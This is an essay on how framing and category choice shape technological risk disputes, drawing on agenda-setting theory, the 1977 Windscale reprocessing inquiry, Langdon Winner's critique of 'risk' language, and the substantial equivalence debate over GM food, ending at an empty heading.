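# Framing and category choice in disputes over technological risk

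## What the framing explanation claims

In disputes over technological risk, framing means posing the issue in a way that determines what the question is and which facts are relevant. Scholars who study these disputes have long argued that framing often shapes the outcome before anyone argues about the facts.

A company offers to build an incinerator for a town's rubbish. A consultant estimates how many townspeople each option would kill: one every 20 years for the present landfill, one every 50 years for the incinerator, and one every 200 years for a recycling scheme that costs twice as much as the incinerator. Everybody accepts these figures. The company's engineers call the incinerator the safe choice because it is safer than the landfill, and its opponents call it the dangerous choice because recycling is safer still. Checking the figures again wouldn't settle the dispute, because the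 engineers are asking whether the incinerator would be safer than what the town has now, and the opponents are asking which option is safest. If the council had asked the consultant only to compare the incinerator with the landfill, the consultant would have had no reason to estimate the deaths from recycling, though that estimate would be just as true.

Science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make, use and dispute scientific knowledge and technology, has emphasized this point more than any other academic field. *What is STS?*, by the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard, traces the field to historians, sociologists and scientists of the interwar years and the early Cold War, and credits much of its later shape to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). One stream of work studies science as a social institution, and another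 studies the effects and control of technology, including how societies measure risks and set safety standards. The framing explanation draws on both, since it concerns what happens inside expert work and who outside it benefits.

A category is a class into which people sort cases, and the sorting affects how they test, count or regulate those cases. The company must pay for special disposal if the law classes the incinerator's ash as hazardous waste, but can sell the ash if the law classes it as building material. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, however unlikely the harm is, while risk, in technical use, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A tank of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on how likely the tank is to leak and how many people live downwind. Two experts can therefore agree about what is in the tank and still disagree about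 whether it is "dangerous". In work on AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Whoever writes the items decides, before any model is tested, which behaviour will count.

### Two senses of framing

"Framing" has two meanings that people easily confuse. One is equivalence framing, which presents the same information in logically equivalent words or numbers, as when a doctor quotes a survival rate instead of a death rate. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran the famous experiments on it. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) also counts changes of scale as equivalence framing, such as giving a figure per day instead of per year.

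In arguments over technology, framing mainly means issue framing, which is the choice of which question, considerations and options a dispute is about. The political scientist Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people judge differently depending on whether they hear it described as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Arithmetic cannot convert one description into the other. Brugman and Druckman call this emphasis framing. Slothuus uses the term "issue frames", which suits technical disputes better because the issue itself changes.

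An old survey result that Druckman reports shows how much framing can change people's answers. When interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it, 36% said yes. When interviewers first asked whether a Communist country should let American reporters in, 73% said yes to the question about Communist reporters. The extra question gave respondents no new information about reporters, but it raised the issue of fairness. Druckman therefore places the result nearer to emphasis framing than to equivalence framing, even though the wording of the key question never changed.

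The two senses of framing are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Logically equivalent sentences can still carry different information, as Brugman notes. A speaker who says that two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, reveals something about their own view. Some communication researchers would like to stop studying emphasis frames because they cannot separate the effects of these frames from those of agenda setting, the process by which some issues get public attention and others do not. That overlap is hardly a problem for technical disputes, because the framing claim about these disputes is largely a claim about agendas, with its political science roots in work on agendas from the early 1960s.

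### Power over the agenda

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". His reasoning, quoted in Carpenter's *Agenda Democracy* (2023), was that opponents rarely agree on what the issues are, because whoever defines the alternatives chooses which conflicts people will have, and that choice gives power to some people and not others. One case he had in mind was the segregated American South, where the regime had taken race relations out of politics. People who expect severe punishment for starting a fight tend not to start one, and an outsider may then mistake repression for agreement.

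Politicians can add an issue to a debate as well as remove one. Carpenter retells how Senator Chauncey Depew of New York did this when reformers were pressing for a constitutional amendment to let voters elect US senators directly. Depew bundled the measure with federal enforcement of voting rights, which Southern senators would not accept, and the amendment lost momentum. Much of the public would have wanted a simple vote on direct election, but the bundling removed that option.

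Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz turned the same thought into a criticism of how their colleagues measured power. Their main target in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) was Robert Dahl, whose study of New Haven, Connecticut, *Who Governs?*, had come out the year before (Stone 2006). Dahl looked for power by tracing who got important proposals adopted or blocked. Bachrach and Baratz answered that people can also exercise power by sustaining values and rules of procedure that keep an issue out of public life, and that when they do this well enough, there is no decision to trace. Dahl had found that a New Haven body known as the CAC never vetoed the mayor's proposals, and he took this as a sign of weakness. Bachrach and Baratz argued that it could as plausibly mean the CAC was so strong that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose, since the record of decisions would look the same in both cases.

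A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) developed this into the concept of a nondecision, the exclusion of an issue from the agenda so that nobody ever decides on it. This differs from deciding to do nothing, which is what a council does when it votes down recycling. A nondecision occurs when nobody on the council would dream of raising recycling in the first place. Their example comes from a study of a small rural town, "Springdale", whose school administrators had real grievances. Knowing the town's farming values, its tradition of settling everything by unanimous vote and the scarcity of professionals among its leaders, the administrators chose to keep quiet, so no one in authority ever ruled on their complaints.

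Critics of the concept of nondecisions asked how anyone could observe something that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a nondecision is invisible, but replied that a researcher can still observe the grievance and the values and procedures that suppress it. Criticism continued, and they were still defending the concept in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975).

Their definition is inconsistent about whether nondecision-making has to be deliberate, which matters for technical disputes. Early in the 1963 article, it is a practice of "manipulating" a community's values and institutions, which sounds deliberate. By the end, existing values and rules can be enough by themselves, and the leaders of Springdale sustain the bias "even if indirectly and unconsciously". The framing explanation requires only the weaker version, in which the bias need not be deliberate. A single inquiry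 can also contain both a decision and a nondecision. When the council asks for a comparison of incinerator and landfill, it decides about the incinerator without ever deciding about recycling.

### What different researchers can see

Whether a researcher notices any of this depends a good deal on their method. Martin and Richards (1995), in *Scientific Knowledge, Controversy, and Public Decision-Making*, describe four approaches to studying controversies and apply each to the long dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water.

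A positivist analyst accepts the orthodox scientific view and asks why some people resist it. Such an analyst may well notice how opponents of fluoride frame the issue, but will not examine the dental profession's framing, because the analysis starts from the profession's conclusions. The group politics approach covers organisations, here professional bodies against local citizens' groups, and the resources they can mobilise. It can show rival groups fighting over which questions to ask, but it explains little about nondecisions, where nobody is openly fighting. Constructivists use the same tools to explain the beliefs of scientists on both sides. They can identify the judgement within a trial about what would count as a result, but they tend to focus on the scientists and neglect wider power. Social structural analysts begin from class, profession, the state or patriarchy, and they can suggest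 why a question never came up. In Martin and Richards's sketch, for example, fluoridation appealed to leading dentists partly because it did not threaten the sugary food industry. But such broad concepts are poorly suited to explaining what happened in a particular committee.

Martin and Richards would combine the approaches, but they acknowledge that none is neutral in its effects. Positivists end up supporting orthodoxy, while constructivists, by treating both sides alike, lend credibility to the side with less scientific authority, whatever they intend. That is a reason for some caution when STS scholars report that an expert body has framed a question, since equal suspicion of both sides does more damage to the side with more authority.

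### The argument

Set out step by step, the framing explanation has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People argue a technical dispute over the facts that they admit as relevant.
2. Facts alone do not settle which facts are relevant.
3. Particular people or institutions usually settle that beforehand.
4. Different settlements favour different outcomes.

Therefore those who settle what is relevant influence the result, in a way that the argument over facts does not show.

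The philosophical part of the explanation is the claim that facts alone do not settle which facts are relevant, and it is hard to deny. Whether the council should compare the incinerator with the landfill or with recycling depends on what it wants to achieve and what it will pay, not on the consultant's three death rates alone. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, the science-policy scholar Sarewitz (2004) thinks more research tends to make that kind of choice harder to settle, because science supplies each side with its own body of relevant and legitimate facts. In an essay in American Scientist, he calls this an "excess of objectivity", which arises because nature is complicated and each of the many disciplines that study it gives a factual but incomplete view.

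The framing explanation does not imply that all frames are equally good. *Technologies of Humility* (Jasanoff, 2003), a statement of the STS view, discusses policies that test chemicals one at a time. Such tests cannot show what several chemicals do together, and in ordinary life people are exposed to several at once. If the aim is to protect people's health, this fact counts heavily against framing risk one chemical at a time, but no test can establish what the aim should be.

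Who decides what counts as relevant, and how early, has to be established from evidence in each case. It could be a minister who writes an inquiry's terms of reference, a legislature, or nobody in particular, where a profession follows its habits. Jasanoff emphasises these habits most, arguing that expert methods exclude positions that people cannot express in the experts' terms, and that claims of objectivity hide the judgement involved. She points to Bhopal in India, where an American-designed chemical plant released a poisonous gas in 1984 and killed thousands. The chemical industry afterwards improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk, but it developed no new method for assessing what happens when a company moves a technology into a very different industrial culture.

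Even with the word "usually", the third premise is a strong claim, because people sometimes reopen settled questions. Carpenter describes how petitioners against slavery in Britain and the United States pressed legislatures to take up the issue, which many people in earlier debates had assumed legislatures could not or should not touch.

The fourth premise can also fail. If the recycling scheme in the invented town caused a death every 30 years instead of every 200, the incinerator would be safest whichever question the council asked. Even a high-handed choice of question would then make no difference to the answer. Anyone who says that framing decided a dispute therefore has to show that another defensible question would have led to a different answer, not only that the question asked was narrow.

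Framing can affect a dispute without false facts or bad faith. All three of the consultant's figures can be right, and an inquiry can omit the recycling figure even if every sentence in it is accurate. Depew may have been scheming, which is the usual reading and the one Carpenter finds more realistic, or he may have sincerely wanted voting rights on the agenda. The simple vote disappeared in either case. *Two Faces of Power* goes further and describes a form of domination in which those who dominate "are not conscious of it themselves", because nobody has ever seriously challenged them. A toxicologist who has tested one chemical at a time for a whole career may never have thought of that practice as a choice.

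For the same reason, showing how an inquiry was framed does not refute its findings. A council that discovers its inquiry was too narrow still has good evidence that the incinerator would kill fewer people than the landfill, but it does not yet know how recycling compares.

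## How the question put to an inquiry limits the facts that count

The council with the incinerator asked an obviously narrow question. The framing explanation is harder to apply to the Windscale Inquiry of 1977, a British public inquiry into a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, because the judge in charge let people raise almost anything. Critics still accused him of settling the matter by how he posed it.

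### A hundred days of hearings

Spent nuclear fuel is still mostly uranium, with up to 1% plutonium and 2–3% highly radioactive waste. Reprocessing separates these so that the uranium and plutonium can be used in new fuel, though plutonium can also be used in bombs. The Windscale site, on the Cumbrian coast, had reprocessed metal fuel since 1952. In March 1977 British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL), which ran the site, applied for outline planning permission to build the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) for the oxide fuel of newer reactors. THORP would have about twice the capacity Britain needed, and BNFL planned to use the rest for fuel from foreign customers such as Japan.

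Local authorities normally decide planning applications, but Peter Shore, the Secretary of State for the Environment, took this one over and ordered an inquiry. He told the House of Commons that he wanted "a full and thorough investigation of all the important issues" (Hansard, *Windscale Inquiry Report*, 1978). He appointed a judge, Mr Justice Parker, to hold the inquiry with the help of a radiobiologist and a chemical engineer. Parker counted 146 witnesses and some 1,500 documents over 100 days (*The Windscale Inquiry*, 1978). By BNFL's count, the objectors had 40 of those days and 84 witnesses, while the company had 30 days and 17 witnesses. In *After Parker* (1978), Greenhalgh, a former director of an industry body, the British Nuclear Forum, quotes these figures in the inquiry's defence.

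Parker listed 17 objections. Some concerned ordinary planning matters, such as whether newcomers would take the new jobs and overload the housing and sewers. Others concerned matters far beyond Cumbria. Objectors argued that Britain did not need the plant, that it would help other countries to get nuclear weapons, and that guarding plutonium against terrorists would mean intolerable intrusion into people's lives. They thought permission would pre-empt the decision about fast breeder reactors, which run on plutonium and can produce more of it than they use. They also doubted that the regulators were independent or competent enough to protect the public.

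At the outset Parker had reduced all this to three questions. Should Britain reprocess oxide fuel from its own reactors at all? If so, should BNFL do it at Windscale? And if so, should the plant be twice the size Britain needed, so that it could take foreign fuel? When he wrote his report, he still thought these covered every issue. In January 1978 he recommended building the plant, and in May the House of Commons approved it by 224 votes to 80.

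### How commitments became questions of fact

In *Rationality and Ritual* (1982), Brian Wynne attacked the assumptions behind judicial inquiries of this kind. He had played a prominent part in this one for an objectors' group called the Network for Nuclear Concern.

Wynne's argument begins with the procedure a judge takes for granted, in which witnesses testify on oath, each side cross-examines the other, and the judge decides whom to believe. This is a good way to settle a disagreement about a fact. But much of the conflict at Windscale was about what kind of energy supply and society Britain should commit itself to, and whether people should trust the organisations in charge. A judge can deal with such a conflict only by turning it into questions that a witness can get right or wrong. Concerns that can't be turned into such questions then look like emotion, or like somebody else's business.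 The final report appears to state what the inquiry found to be true, although it supports a political choice, and the public can do little except accept it. Wynne told Antonsen and Nilsen (2013), in *Strife of Brian*, that he had tried to show how "scientific-legal rationality became a ritual of broader public authority for political commitments".

Parker's paragraphs show the translation. One party had told him that God never made plutonium. Parker replied that a natural reactor in Gabon had made some in the distant past, and that talk of a "Faustian bargain" was therefore "no more than emotive nonsense". He was right about Gabon, but people who speak of a Faustian bargain usually mean that society is taking on a power it will have to guard for longer than any society has lasted, and a prehistoric ore deposit has no bearing on that worry.

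Parker narrowed the civil liberties objection in a similar way. Objectors expected surveillance to grow slowly, along with the country's dependence on plutonium, until nobody could turn back. Parker declined to assess anything so distant unless they could show that building THORP committed Britain to large numbers of plutonium-fuelled reactors, and he found that they had not. That left the effect of THORP by itself, and nobody seriously claimed that one more plant would do much harm to civil liberties. He thought the time for a wider inquiry would come some 15 years later, after a commercial fast breeder had run successfully, which the objectors argued would be too late.

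Parker also excluded evidence about existing security measures, because the rules barred him from admitting anything contrary to the public interest. All sides accepted the restriction. He stressed that, as a result, he had not examined the measures in any detail when he found no security reason to refuse permission.

Parker considered whether the control bodies could be trusted, and after listening to their officials he had "no doubt as to the integrity of those concerned". This did not answer the doubt about independence, because an honest official can still work within an arrangement that favours the industry. Parker did look at part of the arrangement and found a real fault that the objectors had missed. When ministers proposed to alter a limit on radioactive discharges, BNFL had a right to a hearing and the county council had none. He recommended putting local bodies on an equal footing.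 Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* later examined trust among Cumbrian sheep farmers.

Wynne told Antonsen and Nilsen that policymakers everywhere set the terms of reference for scientific advisers, and that these terms often determine what comes out as impartial knowledge. The Windscale inquiry fits this only loosely. Parker's official terms were broad and included "other aspects of the national interest". He later narrowed the inquiry through what he required people to prove before he would count a matter as relevant.

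Parker did not apply that requirement evenly. He would not consider liberty in the 1990s because nobody could know what circumstances would be like then. On energy, he treated the same uncertainty as a reason to build. Since nobody could forecast supply and demand in 2000, he thought it prudent to make as sure as possible of having enough. Uncertainty about the future therefore counted against the objectors on both subjects. One could defend the difference on the grounds that the government had promised another inquiry before anyone built a commercial fast breeder, while a country that runs short of power cannot quickly make up for plants it failed to build. But that defence is a judgement about which mistake would be worse, and no witness could have established it under cross-examination.

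### The case for the inspector

Someone had to decide whether BNFL could build its plant, and an inspector who gives equal weight to both sides cannot recommend anything. After the report came out, seventeen of the objectors' witnesses wrote to *The Times* that Parker had "misunderstood, misrepresented, distorted or ignored" their evidence. Greenhalgh replies that Parker's job was to give the grounds for his judgement, not to summarise everybody's views. He also notes that counsel for Friends of the Earth, one of the main objectors, praised the tribunal's integrity and independence during the hearings, and that the group complained of lopsided judgement only after it had lost. This is weaker evidence against the complaint than it seems, because an honest and independent judge can still pose the question badly.

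Some of the criticism was unfair, however. *Windscale Report* (1978), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, accuses Parker of reaching his view on the spread of nuclear weapons without even trying to describe the detailed evidence on either side. But he set out both arguments, named the principal witnesses and quoted at length from the questioning of Friends of the Earth's leading witness. He also argued that THORP would produce no plutonium for at least ten years, whereas countries that could not get their fuel reprocessed abroad would immediately have a motive to build their own plants.

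The objectors also won points. Parker agreed that Britain did not need THORP to keep the fast breeder option open, because plutonium from older types of fuel could supply its first eight fast breeders. An opponent of the plant used this concession in the final Commons debate (Hansard, *Windscale Special Development Order*). Shore also announced that the government had immediately accepted 12 of Parker's recommendations to BNFL and the pollution and safety authorities (Hansard, 1978).

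Greenhalgh would have inquiries find the facts and Parliament weigh the values. Shore made a similar point when he told the Commons, in Hansard, that the planning application was "patently of small importance" beside the wider issues. But the Windscale inquiry did not keep to this division. Shore (1978), in *Peter Shore*, named three considerations that had influenced him: danger to health and the environment, a threat to democratic life, and the spread of nuclear weapons. Parker had already reached conclusions on all three. On weapons, he wrote that he could not assess whether returning plutonium to customers or refusing to reprocess for them carried the greater risk, and that the government would have to. Yet a few lines later he concluded that granting permission would tend to limit the spread of weapons. Parker had therefore already done much of the weighing that some MPs wanted to do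 themselves.

David Pearce of Aberdeen University, who led a research project on the inquiry, thought no procedure could resolve a conflict between value systems. He wanted the report to set out in full the arguments objectors had put to Parker for a society with low economic growth. Wynne would have kept cross-examination but chosen assessors with a wider range of views, even if their report came to no conclusion. Greenhalgh objects that this would merely weaken inquiries. Wynne's proposal would have a drawback, but a minister with an inconclusive report must still decide, and do so in his own name.

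It is harder to say whether another defensible question would have produced a different answer. The obvious alternative question was whether Britain needed to decide yet, and Friends of the Earth did ask for a delay of at least ten years. Parker considered this at length and agreed that energy needs alone did not require an early start. But he judged that fuel clad in stainless steel might not keep safely in storage ponds for that long, because tests on fuel from a prototype reactor had found corrosion that could pierce the cladding after three or four years. The case against delay therefore rested on evidence as well as framing. That evidence was thin because, as Parker explained, the industry had assumed for so long that spent fuel would be reprocessed that it had done little or no research on storing it. The assumption was much older than the inquiry, so changing the question in 1977 could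 not have made up for the decades of missing research.

### What became of the plant

THORP opened in 1994, seven years later than Parker had expected, and stopped reprocessing in 2018. Britain never built a commercial fast breeder. A committee of MPs, examining plans to privatise part of BNFL, concluded that "reprocessing on the current scale [is] based on a number of false premises", according to edie's *MPs question the future of BNFL's nuclear fuel reprocessing*.

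THORP's later history only partly supports the objectors. They had feared that the plant would lead Britain to depend on plutonium-fuelled reactors. It did not, which supports Parker's refusal to treat the plant as a commitment to such reactors. The objectors had also doubted that the country needed THORP, and the MPs' verdict gives that doubt some support. Neither outcome shows whether Parker asked the right questions. A well-framed inquiry can approve a plant that later loses its purpose, and Parker allowed for that when he compared money spent on a redundant THORP to an insurance premium. The plant's history also does not show that a wider inquiry would have stopped it, since both the government and the main opposition party supported his recommendations.

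### When a hazard becomes a risk

At Windscale a judge narrowed the dispute by drawing up the questions. A choice of vocabulary can have much the same effect, as Winner (1986) argues about the word "risk" in *The Whale and the Reactor*. His chapter "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby" takes its title from an American folk tale in which Brer Rabbit punches a figure made of tar and gets stuck to it. Winner thinks that people who want to protect health or the environment similarly get stuck when they agree to debate risks.

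His example of a hazard is a deep pit beside the path to a school. People who see it as a hazard will want someone to fill it or fence it. If they saw it as a risk, they would ask how likely a child is to fall in, how bad the injury would be, and whether a fence is worth the money. Calling something a risk also brings its benefits into the discussion, because in ordinary speech people take risks for some gain, as investors and gamblers do. Anyone who agrees to discuss a chemical plant as a risk has partly conceded that the plant does some good and that they share in it.

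Scientists also demand proof because they try hard not to announce an effect that isn't there. When their standard governs a public dispute, a chemical is presumed safe until somebody proves it harmful. Winner cites a study of Love Canal, an abandoned chemical dump in New York State. The study's author found signs of chromosome damage among the residents but urged prudence in interpreting them because he had no contemporary control group. Winner observes that researchers had to study the consequences with scrupulous care even though people may have dumped the chemicals recklessly.

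Parker's report contains a good example of the kind of comparison Winner dislikes. Parker wrote that a radiation dose at 10% of the legal limit would be about half the extra natural radiation a person gets by moving from a brick house in London to a granite one in Aberdeen. The arithmetic is sound, and he added that he did not mean people could ignore such a dose. But the comparison leaves out the fact that someone who moves to Aberdeen chooses to go and presumably gains something by it.

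Yet the same report shows how risk language can help a victim. Parker imagined a man who worked at Windscale for 20 years, received 1 rem of radiation a year (about ten times the natural background) and died of lung cancer at 72. No doctor could tell whether radiation had caused the cancer. Other causes would be more likely at that age, so a claim for compensation would fail even if radiation had killed him. As long as the law recognises only harm that is provable in the individual case, the company pays nothing for such deaths. The evidence for them comes from risk estimates, which give the number of cancers a given dose will cause in a large group. Some people at the inquiry wanted to use those estimates to presume that radiation was to blame when a cancer victim had received more than a certain dose. Parker would not recommend this, because the company would then also pay for cancers it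 had not caused.

Risk language is also useful when every option is hazardous. Britain already had spent fuel in 1977, and both storing and reprocessing it were hazardous. Calling both options hazards gave nobody a reason to prefer either.

Winner overstates how much vocabulary affects the burden of proof, which also depends on who needs permission from whom. Parker discussed radioactive discharges in terms of risk throughout, but he still wanted the authorities to make the operator show that it could not practicably avoid a discharge. A regulator who does this uses estimates of risk to make demands on a company.

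Winner allows one exception, early research on recombinant DNA (DNA that combines genetic material from different sources), where he thinks the uncertainty was great enough to make "risk" the right word. He does not compare disputes to show that those argued in terms of risk led to weaker rules, so his claim remains an argument about how people use a word. It is most convincing when the harm is plain and everyone knows its source, because calculating probabilities then adds little but delay. It is also persuasive when the objection was never mainly about safety. Winner complains that argument over the safety of nuclear power crowded out nearly every other question people might have asked about it.

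### Calling the public irrational

Parker thought many anxieties about nuclear power sprang from "a fear of anything nuclear", and that the public needed more reliable information. He wrote that he would take these anxieties into account "however irrational and misplaced they may be". The American sociologists Freudenburg and Pastor (1992) argue in *Public Responses to Technological Risks* that this way of describing opponents is itself a frame. If people reject nuclear waste sites wherever they are proposed, a researcher can ask what is wrong with the people or what is wrong with the sites. Researchers had mostly asked about the people, as many risk specialists did after the 1975 US reactor safety study. The same quarrel can be labelled "NIMBY" ("not in my back yard"), which draws attention to the opponents, or "LULU" ("locally unwanted land use"), which draws attention to the facility.

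Freudenburg and Pastor also gather evidence against the view that the public is ignorant and hysterical. Campaigns to educate people about facilities such as nuclear waste sites were, if anything, accompanied by rising opposition in the United States and several Asian countries. Communities near American nuclear power stations supported nuclear power more than other people did until the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In 19 cases of toxic contamination reviewed by the sociologist Kurt Finsterbusch, citizens alerted officials to the problem, and in 18 they found the officials' response inadequate. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the last figure reflects the citizens' own judgment and agencies may campaign hardest where opposition is already growing. But it is hard to attribute the shift after Three Mile Island to ignorance, since the neighbours turned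 against the technology after learning something new about it.

Freudenburg and Pastor's account of regulation suggests why officials would favour this frame. They point to the grey area between clearly safe and clearly dangerous, where a regulator can defend a strict limit or a loose one. Residents press for strictness, while industry pressure and a tight budget push the regulator towards leniency. When the public trusts the regulator and stops watching, the pressure for strictness fades, enforcement slackens, and an accident becomes more likely. If one happens, critics gain credibility, the public becomes less deferential, and the regulator comes under pressure to tighten up. Freudenburg and Pastor call this the "laxity-legitimacy loop". The loop can correct itself, but officials or companies can interfere with it by persuading people that the critics are selfish or hysterical. The regulator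 can then keep the public's trust without becoming stricter.

The loop is a model that the sociologists Freudenburg and Pastor proposed in a diagram. They called for empirical tests of the thinking behind it but did not track trust, enforcement and accidents at any agency over time. Researchers who did so would have to show that enforcement weakened after trust rose and that accidents followed, and rule out simpler causes such as ageing equipment. Freudenburg and Pastor also grant that some public fears are unreasonable, and that officials who call for public education may only want an informed public.

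The charge of irrationality is not always a way of avoiding the issue, because objectors sometimes get their facts wrong. At the Windscale inquiry, one objector suggested that lakes supplying Manchester contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Parker had the water sampled, and any tritium was below the level the laboratory could detect, which settled the point without a theory about the objector.

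## How a category decided which tests genetically modified food needed

Because the nuclear industry assumed it would reprocess spent fuel, little research was done on storing it. Regulators can create a similar gap when they categorize a new product, because the category determines which tests are required. In the 1990s, regulators judged many genetically modified (GM) foods "substantially equivalent" to ordinary ones. In 1999, three critics accused them of using the phrase to avoid toxicity tests.

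In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) explain why people seldom notice such gaps. Once people have built a classification into forms, permits and routines, they stop seeing it until it breaks down or somebody contests it. They write that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", which Bowker and Star think is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Showing that a category favours someone is therefore not yet a criticism of it. Whether the sorting was reasonable is also a separate question from what evidence people gathered or failed to gather because of it.

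### Comparing a new food with an old one

By 1990 companies were preparing to sell food from plants into which they had inserted new genes, and they wanted official approval to reassure consumers. That year the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) held a joint consultation, whose report was published as *Strategies for assessing the safety of foods produced by biotechnology* (1991). According to edie, the consultation recommended that regulators mainly compare a GM food's composition with that of its natural counterpart, and ask for further tests, case by case, only if they found important differences.

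The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, set up its own working group in 1990. The group introduced the term "substantial equivalence" to food safety in 1993, in the OECD's *Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology*. It concluded that if a new food is substantially equivalent to an existing one, regulators can treat it the same way and expect no additional safety concerns. Otherwise, they should concentrate on the differences. The group counted a food as safe if there was a reasonable certainty that its intended use would do no harm. People have judged traditional foods by long experience, even though some contain natural poisons, such as cassava root, which is toxic until it is processed.

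One of the OECD's examples is a potato with an added gene for a protein from the coat of a virus. People have long eaten potatoes naturally infected with such viruses, and nobody has linked the coat proteins to poisoning. The modified potato would therefore count as equivalent to an infected one, provided it did not contain far more of the protein. Regulators would also have to consider whether the modification had disturbed the potato's natural toxins or main nutrients. A history of safe use in one plant does not always carry over to another. Cowpeas contain a substance that blocks a digestive enzyme, but they are safe to eat because people cook them. If a breeder moved the gene for that substance into another plant, regulators would have to ask whether people cook that plant thoroughly enough.

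To make the comparison, a developer ideally grows the modified plant and its closest unmodified relative under identical conditions, then measures nutrients and known toxins in both. If a difference is statistically significant, the developer checks whether it falls within the range found among ordinary varieties. Assessors examine any protein made by the new gene separately. *The concept of substantial equivalence in safety assessment of foods* (Schauzu, 2000) explains that they compare the protein's structure with those of known toxins and allergens, and test how quickly simulated digestion breaks it down. Under substantial equivalence, GM food was therefore still subject to toxicology, but toxicologists were directed to the new protein rather than the food as a whole.

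### Testing a potato like an additive

The alternative was to treat GM foods like food additives. To test an additive, toxicologists feed it to animals at several doses and find the highest dose that causes no observed harm. They divide this by a safety factor, usually 100, to get an acceptable daily intake for people. If that dose in rats is 500 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable intake is 5 mg per kilogram, or 350 mg a day for a 70 kg person.

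This works badly for a potato. Suppose the same person eats 350 g of potato a day, which is 5 g per kilogram of body weight. To test a hundred times that dose, toxicologists would have to feed each rat half its own weight in potato every day. The rats would fall ill from an unbalanced diet long before reaching that amount. Suppose they eat ten times the human dose, 50 g per kilogram, with no ill effects. Dividing by 100 gives an acceptable intake of 35 g a day, a tenth of what the person already eats. That limit would depend on how much potato a rat can eat, not on whether the potato is dangerous.

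Schauzu, who worked at a German federal institute for consumer health, points out that a new protein may make up less than 0.1% of all the protein in a food, among more than 5,000 others. Toxicologists can compensate for the small amount by giving animals high doses of the isolated protein. But that tests only the protein, so it is enough only if the modification has changed nothing else important.

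### The charge and the replies

The science policy researcher Erik Millstone, the epidemiologist Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer, the director of GeneWatch UK, attacked the concept in *Nature* on 7 October 1999. In a passage that IATP quotes, they called it "a commercial and political judgment masquerading as if it were a scientific one".

In "Beyond 'substantial equivalence'" (1999), Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer argued that nobody had defined how different a GM food could be before it stopped being equivalent, and that scientists could not reliably predict whether a food was toxic from its chemical composition. For example, winemakers have studied the chemistry of grapes for centuries, yet nobody understands how a grape's genes produce its flavour. They thought regulators had adopted substantial equivalence mainly as an excuse for not requiring toxicity tests, which would have cost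 companies time and money and led to limits on how much of their products people could eat. They wanted companies to run such tests and set acceptable daily intakes, though they conceded that the tests were slow, expensive and hard to interpret.

The complaint about definitions was sound. Schenkelaars Biotechnology Consultancy's *GM Food Crops and Application of Substantial Equivalence in the European Union* (2001), a study for a Dutch consumer foundation, found that the EU still had no working definition of substantial equivalence four years after writing it into law. It also described a review that found company data often lacked figures for natural toxins. In one case, the level of a natural toxin differed significantly between a modified oilseed rape plant and its unmodified control. The level varied even more between growing sites, and the company regarded such variation as normal. The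 reviewers asked how much variation was acceptable and which variations might be dangerous.

Henry Miller (1999) replied that the critics had misunderstood the term "substantial equivalence". He wrote that it was regulatory shorthand for foods that needed no special scrutiny, and that nobody had meant it as a scientific principle. Miller had been the founding director of the biotechnology office at the US Food and Drug Administration and a member of the OECD's expert group. A White House adviser in the group had suggested borrowing the term from American rules on medical devices, which use it for new devices that do not differ materially from older ones.

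Miller also accused the critics of inconsistency. They demanded no toxicity tests for the dozens of new varieties that breeders bring out every year by conventional methods. Some of these varieties come from "wide crosses", which move genes between species or even genera and produce plants that could not exist in nature. Conventional breeding had also produced some potatoes with harmful levels of solanine, a natural toxin. If regulators should test GM plants because nobody fully understands how genes affect toxicity, they should test conventionally bred plants too.

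Millstone's team suggested that a new gene and a weedkiller might together make Monsanto's herbicide-resistant soybeans toxic. The plant scientists Anthony Trewavas and Christopher Leaver replied that by this logic someone would have to test every new crop variety with every pesticide, fertiliser, disease and growing environment, which would mean an unmanageable number of toxicity tests (Radford, *Guardian*, 1999).

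Derek Burke, a former chairman of the British government's advisory committee on novel foods, called the soybean suggestion "bizarre". He said that GM food had been on sale for four years and that 300 million Americans were eating it with no sign of a problem. He also found it "beyond belief" that there had been an international conspiracy to impose such food on a gullible public. He complained in a letter quoted by Reuters (1999) that the critics had denigrated the whole regulatory process. Peter Kearns of the OECD and Paul Mayers of Health Canada added that 60 experts from 19 countries had produced the principle before any GM food reached the shops.

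The charge of inconsistency is hard to answer, because the critics gave no good reason to test only one kind of new plant. But it does not show that either kind had received enough testing. Burke's argument from experience is weaker, because four years of sales would probably have revealed a food that quickly made many people ill, but not one that slightly raised the rate of a common disease.

Miller conceded more in his first reply than he seems to have intended. If equivalence is a tool for regulators, then deciding how much difference to tolerate is partly a policy judgment, which is close to what Millstone and his colleagues said. The OECD had nonetheless presented equivalence as the basis of a "scientific approach". The critics gave less support for their claim that the judgment was commercial. Companies certainly gained from avoiding acceptable daily intakes, but the toxicological case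 against setting them for whole foods is good regardless of who benefited.

A disputed experiment of the time shows why comparing composition is useful even to someone who wants animal tests. Stanley Ewen and Arpad Pusztai fed rats potatoes that had been genetically modified to make a snowdrop protein. They reported effects on the gut and suspected that both the protein and the modification itself contributed. According to Schauzu, however, the modified potatoes differed substantially in composition from the parent variety, and the published paper did not report these data. The Royal Society judged the study inadequate partly because other differences between the potatoes might have caused the effects.

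### What the experts revised in 2000

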